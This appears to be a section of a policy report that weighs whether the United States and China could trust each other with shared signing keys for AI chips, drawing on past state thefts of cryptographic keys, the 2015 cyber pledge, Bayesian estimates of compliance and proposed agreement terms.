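| Microsoft, 2023 | China | A signing key created in 2016 | Analysis by Microsoft and US agencies | About a month after the first known use |
| SIM cards, 2010 | United States and Britain | Millions of phone encryption keys | Leaked British documents | About five years later |
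| Crypto AG, from 1970 | United States and West Germany | Control of a cipher-machine maker | A Swiss parliamentary inquiry | Decades later |

### Hackers linked to China

RSA, an American security company, sold small devices called SecurID tokens that display a new login code about once a minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number, so a thief who has that number can produce the codes without the token.

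In March 2011 RSA told its customers in an open letter that it had spotted an "extremely sophisticated" attack in progress. The intruders still took information about SecurID. RSA didn't specify what they had taken. It said it was confident that nobody could use the information for a successful direct attack on a customer, but warned that it could weaken SecurID's protection as part of a broader attack.

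Less than three months later, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the maker of the F-35, according to IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). General Keith Alexander, then head of Cyber Command, had every RSA token in the Defense Department replaced. In *Statement of General Keith B. Alexander* (2012), he told the Senate that he had seen no related intrusions into the department's networks, but that intruders had breached some users outside it. RSA noticed the theft almost at once, but the thieves still had time to use what they took.

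The public evidence against China was thin at first. In October 2011, RSA blamed two hacking groups connected to a "nation state" that it would not name, according to SiliconANGLE's *RSA Blames "Nation State" and Tag-Team Hackers* (2011). The following March, a senator asked Alexander for an unclassified example of Chinese hacking. Alexander said China had stolen some of RSA's "underlying software" but offered no public evidence, according to Breaking Defense (2012).

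The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gave a fuller account 13 years after the theft. The board, a panel of US officials and private experts, wrote that the thieves had taken the secret keys that generate SecurID codes. It also reported that Google had linked the RSA theft to Storm-0558, the group behind the Microsoft intrusion.

The Microsoft case is more like the theft of a chip key, because the stolen key produced signatures. Microsoft's email service lets in users who present a digital pass signed by Microsoft. From at least May 15, 2023, Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own passes. It got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Its victims included Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and Commerce Secretary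 Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the controls on chip exports to China.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the procedure contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted its staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software also let it open business and government accounts. Chip operators could also be tempted to put off replacing a key, because a mistake might shut down a data centre.

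The State Department discovered the intrusion on June 15, before Microsoft had noticed it, through an alert that the department's analysts had written themselves. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra, and few if any of the other victims had it. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised a device. It did not realise that someone else was signing with its key until June 26, six weeks after the first known break-in.

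Nobody outside the group is known to have worked out how it got the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board found in March 2024 that Microsoft did not know how or when the group stole it. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. In September 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably come from a file saved when one of its systems crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it.

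Microsoft also suspected that the theft was connected to Storm-0558's 2021 intrusion into its corporate network through an engineer's compromised device, but it had no specific evidence for this either. If the suspicion is right, the group may have had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. Otherwise, the theft could have happened at any time between 2016 and May 2023.

The group could also have used the key to enter other Microsoft services. Microsoft thinks the group held back after weighing what it could learn against the risk of getting caught. Someone with a stolen chip key would have the same reason to use it sparingly. But the key helped investigators once Microsoft had revoked it and no longer signed anything with it. Every pass that carried its signature after that had to be a forgery, and the company could search its logs for those forgeries. Governments could trace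 forged chip signatures in the same way, but only on chips that report what they are running.

The case for blaming China is fairly strong. Microsoft recognised servers that Storm-0558 had used, and the hackers had read the email of staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. The FBI and the US cyber defence agency thought the operation looked like the work of a state. Google's analysts also linked at least one entity associated with Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies in which hackers tried to find out where the companies kept the keys to their login systems. If these links are right, people working for China have been looking for such keys for well over a decade. But outsiders can't check much of this, because many of the board's footnotes read only "Anonymized".

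In a smaller case, the US Treasury told Congress in December 2024 that hackers sponsored by the Chinese state had obtained a key belonging to BeyondTrust, which provided its remote technical support. They used it to get into Treasury employees' computers and read unclassified documents. This is a looser parallel because the key controlled access to a service and did not sign software. China denied involvement. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai whom it tied to the MSS.

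### American agencies

Every SIM card contains a secret key that protects the link between a phone and its network, and the phone company keeps a copy. A spy with the key can decrypt intercepted calls, including some recorded earlier, without leaving a trace on the company's network.

In February 2015, The Intercept (2015) published documents from Edward Snowden about a joint operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ. In 2010, the agencies searched the email of people who worked for SIM card makers and phone companies for files of keys. The card makers sent these files to the phone companies, often with weak encryption and occasionally with none. In one two-week trial, the agencies got 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses. The documents cover only three months of collection, during which the agencies took millions of keys.

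Chinese companies were among the targets. More of the harvested email addresses belonged to employees of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, than to any other group. By May 2011, GCHQ was also targeting more than a dozen sites belonging to Gemalto, the world's largest SIM card maker, including one in China.

GCHQ boasted in a slide that it had Gemalto's "entire network". Gemalto (2015) investigated for six days and concluded that an NSA and GCHQ operation "probably happened". It had noticed two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 but could not tell who was behind them. It said the intrusions could not have led to a massive theft of keys, because the intruders reached only its office networks, where it did not store keys. It added that stolen keys would work only against older 2G phones, and that it had never sold cards to four of the twelve phone companies in the documents. One of the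 four was a Somali company from which the agencies reportedly took 300,000 keys.

In a second article, The Intercept (2015) reported that experts found Gemalto's claims about its security highly questionable. Six days is very little time to rule out a theft five years earlier, and Gemalto had customers to reassure. But its point about the Somali company is a good one. The documents are strong evidence that the agencies collected keys on a large scale, since the agencies wrote them for their own use, but they are weaker evidence that most of the keys came from Gemalto.

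GCHQ's automated method failed against phone companies in Pakistan, even though they were priority targets. Gemalto confirmed that it had sent keys to its Pakistani customers through a secure system. The agencies were mostly exploiting careless delivery of keys, which governments sharing chip keys could avoid more easily than a determined break-in.

American intelligence didn't need to steal keys from the customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. Those countries trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. According to Swissinfo, the company actually belonged to the CIA and German intelligence, who could freely read the messages its machines encrypted. The two agencies had bought it in 1970 and had the machines rigged. The *Washington Post* and its broadcasting partners revealed the arrangement in February 2020, drawing on the CIA's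 internal history of the operation. The *Post* noted that the Soviet Union and China had never been customers, because they suspected the company of ties to the West.

A committee of the Swiss parliament investigated and confirmed the ownership that November. Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020). *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) says the agency used this knowledge to decrypt other countries' messages and did not inform the responsible minister. Anyone who proposes a neutral country as the third holder of a chip key will have to explain why its intelligence service would behave better than Switzerland's did.

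The closest American parallel to a stolen firmware key is probably Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and was discovered in 2010. Some of its components carried valid signatures from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows computers accepted them as legitimate. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, but neither government has acknowledged it. It is not publicly known how the builders obtained the companies' keys.

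### Spying without a broken promise

Apart from Stuxnet, which was sabotage, these operations look like national-security espionage. The 2015 pledge would not have covered them, regardless of when they took place. The RSA theft comes closest to what the pledge prohibited, because hackers could use forged login codes to steal a company's designs for a competitor. But the only target RSA named was a defence contractor.

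International law has no general ban on spying in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by legal experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre, concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out may be. National laws are stricter. Gerard Schouw, a member of parliament in the Netherlands, where Gemalto had its headquarters, told The Intercept that hacking like that done to the company was not allowed there. The Conversation ran an article on the affair under the headline *Gemalto hack shows how far we are from deciding acceptable ‘security norms’*.

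Governments usually complain about such spying and continue dealing with each other. Blinken flew to Beijing within days of the State Department discovering the breach in June 2023, and Raimondo went in August. Neither country accused the other of breaking an agreement in the cases involving keys, because no agreement between them protected the keys. The cases are therefore good evidence that both governments will take cryptographic secrets when no agreement forbids it, but they don't show whether either would keep a specific promise not to steal the other's key.

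### AI and the lifetime of a key

A chip key would have to stay secret for years, and in 2026 AI made that less certain. AI can help a thief find flaws in the software that guards a key. In April the American AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). AI might also find flaws in the mathematics, which could let someone forge signatures without stealing a key. If an attack cut a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, the work needed to break it would fall from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. If an American company's model found such a flaw in a shared scheme, China would have reason to worry that Washington might learn of it first. Giving each government a new share of the same key would not fix a flaw in the signature method, so the chips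 would need a secure way to switch to a different method.

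## What does the 2015 record imply for trust in shared chip keys?

The 2015 record gives both governments good reason not to rely on a bare promise to leave a chip key alone. It is weaker evidence about a chip-key agreement with inspections and penalties, because the 2015 agreement had neither. Assessments of the 2015 agreement covered commercial hacking and did not discuss chip keys, so applying their arguments to keys is an extrapolation.

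### The sceptic's argument

Doubts about the pledge began at once. Defense One's *Can the U.S. Trust China to Stop Stealing Business Secrets?* (2015) noted that Obama himself seemed unsure whether China would keep its word, and Lemos (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes*, made his criticism in the headline. Eleven years later, Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis said that any teeth the deal once had were "pretty much gone", in a collection of short comments by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety*. A sceptic could extend these doubts to chip keys like this:

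1. China broke a clear promise not to steal.
2. A chip key is worth more than trade secrets.
3. China could hide the theft of a key, as it could hide hacking.
4. So China would not keep a promise to leave the key alone.

China probably broke the pledge, though no court has tested the best evidence, the Hainan indictment. But the pledge was not very clear, because whether a theft broke it depended on the thief's purpose. The breach is therefore weaker evidence of how China would treat a pledge without that loophole.

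A chip key could be worth far more than any single trade secret, but perhaps for a shorter time. A stolen key stops working once chips reject it, while a stolen engine design stays useful for years and can't be recalled. If both governments must normally sign the chips' rules, a government that stole the other's key could set those rules alone until the chips rejected it, freeing its own chips from limits or slowing down its rival's.

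Stolen chip keys would also have different buyers. Local PLA units could sell trade secrets to Chinese companies, so Xi's promise threatened their private income. Few buyers besides the state would want a chip key. A leader who decided not to steal one would therefore have less trouble getting his own hackers to obey, but he would also have a stronger reason to steal it than to steal trade secrets.

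The third premise is only partly right. A thief may be able to copy a key share without leaving any trace, as the Microsoft case suggests, but using a stolen key on chips that report their firmware will probably reveal the theft. The sceptic can reply that a careful government would save the key for a crisis. That is a serious risk unless the governments regularly replace the key, which would force the thief to steal again.

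Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would hold only for a promise like the one made in 2015. China broke a pledge that had no inspections and no agreed penalty. That doesn't show what it would do if it expected to be caught and lose something valuable.

### Keeping the pledge while stealing the key

A government could have kept the 2015 pledge and still stolen a chip key. The pledge forbids only the theft of business information to help companies compete. Suppose MSS hackers copied the American government's key share so that Chinese military data centres could ignore a limit on AI training. The pledge would not forbid this, because the share is not business information and the purpose is military. It would not forbid the NSA from copying China's share either.

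The answer is less obvious if a company holds the key, because Nvidia's signing keys are arguably confidential business information. But a state that stole one to remove a limit on its military chips would not be trying to help a company compete. The theft would start to look like a breach only if the state wanted to free Chinese AI companies from a limit that still bound their American rivals, and even then it could claim a security purpose.

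This exemption limits what anyone can learn from the record. If China had stopped all commercial hacking in September 2015 and never resumed, American negotiators would have had more reason to trust Xi's word in general, but still no evidence that the MSS would pass up a valuable intelligence target because of a promise. Because the agreement didn't cover intelligence targets, the return of commercial hacking is also only indirect evidence of how the MSS would treat such a promise.

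It also makes a key agreement harder to negotiate than the 2015 one. In 2015, the United States did not give up any practice it admitted to. A key agreement would require it to tell its own spies to leave alone one of the most valuable targets in China. James Lewis, in his 2015 commentary for CSIS, doubted that anyone can deter espionage, since even the threat of nuclear war had not stopped Soviet spying. He also suggested that Washington might eventually have to consider constraints on its own actions.

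Rivals have occasionally put particular intelligence activities off limits. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check the other's missiles. That rule protected spying that both sides wanted, so it was easier to accept than a ban on stealing keys would be. But it shows that two governments can protect a specific object without agreeing on which kinds of spying are legitimate.

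A ban on stealing keys would also conflict with using espionage to enforce it. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations of any agreement on AI chips, partly by trying to penetrate each other's intelligence services. China would have no way to tell whether an American agent inside the Chinese office that guards the key share was looking for evidence of cheating or preparing to copy the share. Mattis found much the same problem with checking the 2015 pledge. The two governments would probably have to ban all spying on the signing offices and let inspectors in instead.

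The ban would have to cover more than hacking, because a spy can recruit someone who already has access. Shanklin (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a Chinese government spy*, wrote that Trump had reportedly chosen to do nothing about the allegation. It remains unproven, and no public account connects it to signing keys. But a pledge limited to hacking would not cover such an approach, even if the spy wanted a key. The case also raises doubts about how well a company could protect a key. Military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*.

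### The case for pressure and checks

Someone more hopeful could argue that American pressure and Xi's personal commitment did reduce hacking for a time. On this view, an agreement on chip keys should last longer because outsiders can check keys in ways they could never check hacking.

The evidence that pressure reduced Chinese intrusions is stronger than the evidence that the pledge did. Most of the fall in detected intrusions came after the PLA indictments but before the pledge. Lewis traces the pressure back to December 2013, when American officials gave China an informal paper that discussed sanctions and indictments. He faults the US government for waiting too many months after the indictments before acting again. But the restraint lasted about two years after the pledge, and a chip may stay in service longer than that.

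The claim about checking is true of what people do with chips, but not of the secrets that control them. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify an AI agreement:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

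These methods are designed to oversee projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Several of them might detect a secret training run of that size. Copying a key share would not affect a data centre's power use or network traffic until somebody used the copy. Only a whistleblower, an interview or a spy could reveal the copying itself, and a government could let only a few loyal people know about it.

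Many of the technical methods also remain unbuilt or untested. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access, such as by letting them count chips and install cameras. They consider strong verification crucial whether rivals "trust but verify" or "distrust and verify".

A bigger problem is that partial compliance is worth much less for keys than for trade secrets. If Chinese hacks of American companies did drop by more than 90%, as Alperovitch estimated, every theft that did not happen was a gain for some company. A spy needs to copy a key share only once. Suppose hackers make 20 serious attempts on it a year, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

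1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If pressure cuts the attempts by 90%, to two a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year falls to 19%, but over five years it is still 65%. Pressure on the scale of 2015 would therefore reduce the danger without making the key safe for long.

### How far should the fall and return change anyone's mind?

Consider two views of China. On one view, it never complies with such promises and only tries not to get caught. On the other, it complies while it is under pressure. An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the record should move her from one view to the other:

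new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if China complies under pressure ÷ chance of the record if it never complies).

Here "the record" is the fall in detected hacking followed by its return, and the probabilities are illustrative. If China complies under pressure, this pattern is fairly likely, say 60%, because the threat of sanctions grew and then faded. If China never complies, the pattern is less likely, say 20%, though detected hacking could still have fallen because the hackers became quieter or because Xi was reorganising the PLA. The record is therefore three times as likely if China complies under pressure as if it never complies, so an observer who started at even odds between the two views should end up 75% confident in the first.

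A sceptic could object that 20% is too low. The fall began long before the pledge, and Xi had his own reasons to rein in the PLA. If the figure is 40%, the record is only one and a half times as likely on the second view, and the observer ends up at 60%.

| Confidence beforehand that China complies under pressure | Afterwards, using 20% | Afterwards, using 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% |
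| 80% | 92% | 86% |

The record should therefore move most people somewhat towards the more hopeful view, but it should not make a convinced sceptic and a convinced optimist agree. More reports of the same fall would not help much. FireEye's chart, Symantec's detections and Alperovitch's estimate partly measure that same fall, so an observer who multiplied the odds by three for each of them would become far too confident.

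Even if China complies under pressure, it may not comply once the pressure stops. Suppose the observer is 75% confident that China complies under pressure, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington will keep up the pressure for as long as the key matters. If China complies only under pressure, the chance that it keeps the promise throughout is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. The chance is probably lower for a key, because the 2015 pressure targeted commercial theft, not ordinary spying.

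### China's reasons to distrust Washington

Beijing could similarly argue that the United States would misuse its share of a chip key. It could point out that American agencies have stolen keys and rigged equipment before, that Washington uses its control over technology as leverage, and that American researchers have proposed firmware controls with China in mind.

Stolen keys and rigged equipment are well documented, as the Crypto AG case shows. Aarne and Petrie add two older suspicions, that the NSA deliberately weakened the American encryption standards DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. The suspicion about DES was partly wrong. The NSA did favour a short key, but the design changes that worried outsiders made DES more resistant to an attack they had not yet discovered. The evidence about Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers, is much stronger, and the American standards agency dropped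 it in 2014. A Chinese engineer reviewing an American chip design would have good reason to look for a similar weakness.

Plenty of evidence also shows that Washington uses technology as leverage. It tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying afterwards that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Imran Khalid's commentary *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), which describes how the American record looks from outside, cites a report that the NSA was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive hacking, while American officials warned about Chinese AI that could do the same. If the report is right, China would have to ask how long its key share would stay secret from an agency with such a tool.

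Khalid also describes how Washington relaxed its controls in December 2025, allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Beijing told customs officers not to admit the chips and Chinese firms to hold back their orders. This may have been industrial policy more than distrust, since Bessent attributed the shortage of orders to China's efforts to build its own chips. But China turned down advanced American chips even without a shared key in them, so a scheme that depends on Chinese companies buying American hardware might have little success.

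*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes strengthening export controls with firmware that makes exported chips report their location and need regular authorisation from the company that provides them. This is a proposal and not US policy, but China would have reason to worry that a chip built for joint control could also accept an American command. Requiring both governments' signatures would not remove that worry if an American company had designed the part of the chip that checks them.

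Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each bloc. The device would lock if their outputs did not match, so a backdoor in one processor would not be enough to control it. They think the extra cost could be tolerable, with the security overhead rising from perhaps 5% to 10%. But either side might be able to shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output.

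China's distrust is therefore as reasonable as America's, though the public evidence of violations of the 2015 pledge is stronger against China. Nobody has publicly shown that Washington broke it. This should reassure Beijing only slightly, because Washington had to give up little to keep the pledge. Neither country's record shows that a government would leave a useful key alone just because it had promised to.

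### Commercial hacking and chip keys compared

| Point | Commercial hacking under the pledge | Shared chip keys |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the forbidden act | Depends on the thief's purpose | Can depend on acts alone |
| Visibility | Victims miss many intrusions | Copying may leave no trace, but misuse shows on chips that report |
| Proof of who did it | Must link a hacker to a government and a commercial purpose | Fewer suspects and no need to prove purpose |
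| Gain from cheating | Spread over many thefts | Potentially very large from one theft |
| Speed and reversibility of harm | Usually slow, but the owner can't recall the secret | Possibly within hours, and a new key can't undo what chips have already done |
| Ability to retaliate in kind | Washington ruled it out | Immediate, by refusing to sign |

Proving who was responsible would be easier for a forged signature than for stolen commercial files, mainly because a forged signature is useful to so few people. Suppose a Chinese data centre is running firmware that carries a valid American signature, and the American office has no record of making it. Either someone stole the American key or an American official signed in secret, and the government that benefits is fairly obvious. An accuser would not need to trace stolen files from a hacker in Guangzhou to a company's design office. Some doubt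 would remain, because a third country could forge a signature to set the two governments against each other, and China could claim that the Americans had made the signature themselves to incriminate it.

Misuse of a shared chip key could do harm faster than the theft of trade secrets. A manufacturer that steals an engine design may need years to build the engine, which gives the victim time to sue, complain or develop something better. A forged update could slow down thousands of data centres as soon as they installed it. The governments could reverse that by issuing correct firmware, if the chips would still accept it. They could not undo a secret training run that had already finished, or recover a powerful model copied from a protected chip.

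Retaliation in kind would also bring both benefits and risks. In 2015 Washington could not respond to the theft of trade secrets by stealing some for American companies without giving up the principle it was defending. It had to threaten sanctions instead, which would have hurt American firms that sell in China. With chip keys, either government could respond the same day by refusing to sign the other's licences. That threat is more believable because carrying it out does less harm to the government making it, but the target could refuse to sign as well. Both countries might then lose much of their computing power before anyone had time to check the original accusation.

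### What a key agreement would need

The governments should define breaches by acts that both can observe, whatever the motive. A ban on stealing keys "for strategic advantage" would repeat the 2015 mistake of making a breach depend on motive. A better rule would forbid anyone working for one government from entering the other's signing systems, copying its keys or recruiting the people who guard them, for any reason. Other rules could be even simpler to apply, such as requiring every signature to appear in a shared log within an hour.

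They should also agree in advance on what counts as evidence. In 2015 Washington's best evidence often came from intelligence it was reluctant to publish. But anyone with the public key can confirm that a digital signature is valid, so a government could show a forged signature to its rival, or to the whole world, and often reveal little about its spies. Inspections would need a similar rule, because a government with something to hide can refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest defining refusal as a violation in its own right, as nuclear inspectors in effect already treat it.

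Somebody must then examine the evidence, which the 2015 dialogue was never meant to do. Aarne and Petrie propose a permanent international body that would approve chip designs, keep a register of chips and data centres, and monitor production, perhaps with one representative of each bloc in every factory. A body with only American and Chinese members could still deadlock on a ruling, but both sides would at least be arguing from the same facts.

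The AI incident channel the two governments agreed in September 2026 falls far short of this. Bessent said the dialogue on "superintelligence" would also cover sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

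There has been more progress on involving the armed forces. Lewis wrote that regular talks between the two militaries were the main thing Washington failed to get in 2015. In September 2026 the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An agreement on shared chip keys would need to involve the military and intelligence services, since they would be the most likely to steal the keys.

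In 2015, Lewis also asked how much non-compliance would justify punishment by Washington, what form the punishment should take, and how to avoid delay. An agreement on shared chip keys could answer these questions in its text. The following scale is one possibility, with invented deadlines.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One missed signing deadline | The late side explains within a day, and current licences run for another 30 days |
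| Suspected theft of a key | Both sides switch to new keys within a week, and nobody has to accept blame |
| A signature missing from the log | Inspectors visit the data centre within three days |
| Refused inspection, or confirmed use of a stolen key | The other side may suspend its own limits |

A scale like this would make small penalties more believable, because neither government would have to risk the whole relationship over a late signature. Each would also know which penalty came next. The scale should not let one side lock the other's chips unilaterally. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such enforcement action.

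Replacing the key after a suspected theft is the term with no real equivalent for trade secrets, and it is easy to get wrong. In the earlier example, the private key was 42, the United States held 77 and China held 65. The two governments could refresh their shares by adding 10 to one and subtracting 10 from the other. The new shares, 87 and 55, still add up to 142, so the key is unchanged. An outsider who had copied the old 77 could not combine it with the new 55 to recover the key. But if China had copied the 77, it could add its own old share and recover 42. Refreshing the shares would not help then, because the key would still be 42.

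When the suspected thief is the other government, the chips need a completely new key and must stop accepting the old one. The order to switch also needs separate protection, or the thief could use the stolen key to forge it. Each government could keep a recovery key offline and use it only to authorize the switch. A request should trigger replacement automatically. If the victim had to prove the theft first, it might have to choose between exposing an intelligence source and leaving a stolen key in use. The agreement would have to limit the number of requests, since each one would cause disruption and a hostile government could make them constantly.

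### Talk without signing, or sign and expect cheating?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argued just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that the US and China should talk about AI but sign nothing. Its *AI Dialogue with China* gives two examples of how agreements fail. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build freely, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union did worse by staying in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

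R Street argues that both agreements failed because compliance was hard to check and cheating was easy, which helped cheaters and held back everyone else. It expects the same of AI, where a lawful research programme looks like a forbidden one and there is "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It prefers the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped in crises without limiting anyone's weapons.

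This is a good argument against a promise like the 2015 pledge, but it is less convincing about chips. Inspectors can count chips even if they can't measure what a model is capable of, so chips are AI's closest equivalent to tonnage. If the chips themselves enforced the rules, a government that decided to cheat would also have to steal a key, tamper with hardware or build up a hidden stock. The Soviet example is still worrying, because copying a key is much easier to hide than a weapons programme that employs thousands of people. The hotline wasn't really an alternative to treaties either, since Washington and Moscow agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August.

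Lewis used the same naval treaty in 2015 to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote for CSIS that cheating has been a problem in every arms control agreement since 1922, and that pointing this out is "no brilliant insight" and no reason to hold back. He expected China to backslide, partly because Xi would need time to bring the PLA into line. He saw an agreement as only the "first chapter", which compliance and consequences had to follow. He recommended the work of Ikle, apparently the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that catching a cheater achieves little unless the victim then acts.

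Lewis was right about the backsliding, and Washington did not consistently impose the consequences he considered essential. By September 2026 he sounded less hopeful, saying in the collection by Lewis and colleagues that the United States would want to follow up on China's past commitments, "none of which have particularly come to fruition". This does not refute his earlier advice, since the United States never fully tried it, but it suggests that managing a cheater takes more patience and consistency than Washington has usually shown towards Beijing.

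His approach would work better for breaches of a key agreement such as late signatures, disputed inspections or a few missing chips than for a stolen key. Those smaller breaches resemble the backsliding he had in mind, because each does limited damage and gives the other side time to respond. After a key theft, the other side would not have that time unless the governments changed keys often and could stop chips from acting on a suspicious signature. Without those safeguards, R Street's advice is safer.

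American experts also disagree about how much the current AI dialogue should attempt. According to Brookings, the former Biden official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo would settle for a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as model theft. Brookings considers even Triolo's proposal too ambitious for the next phase. Shared chip keys would go much further than either proposal.
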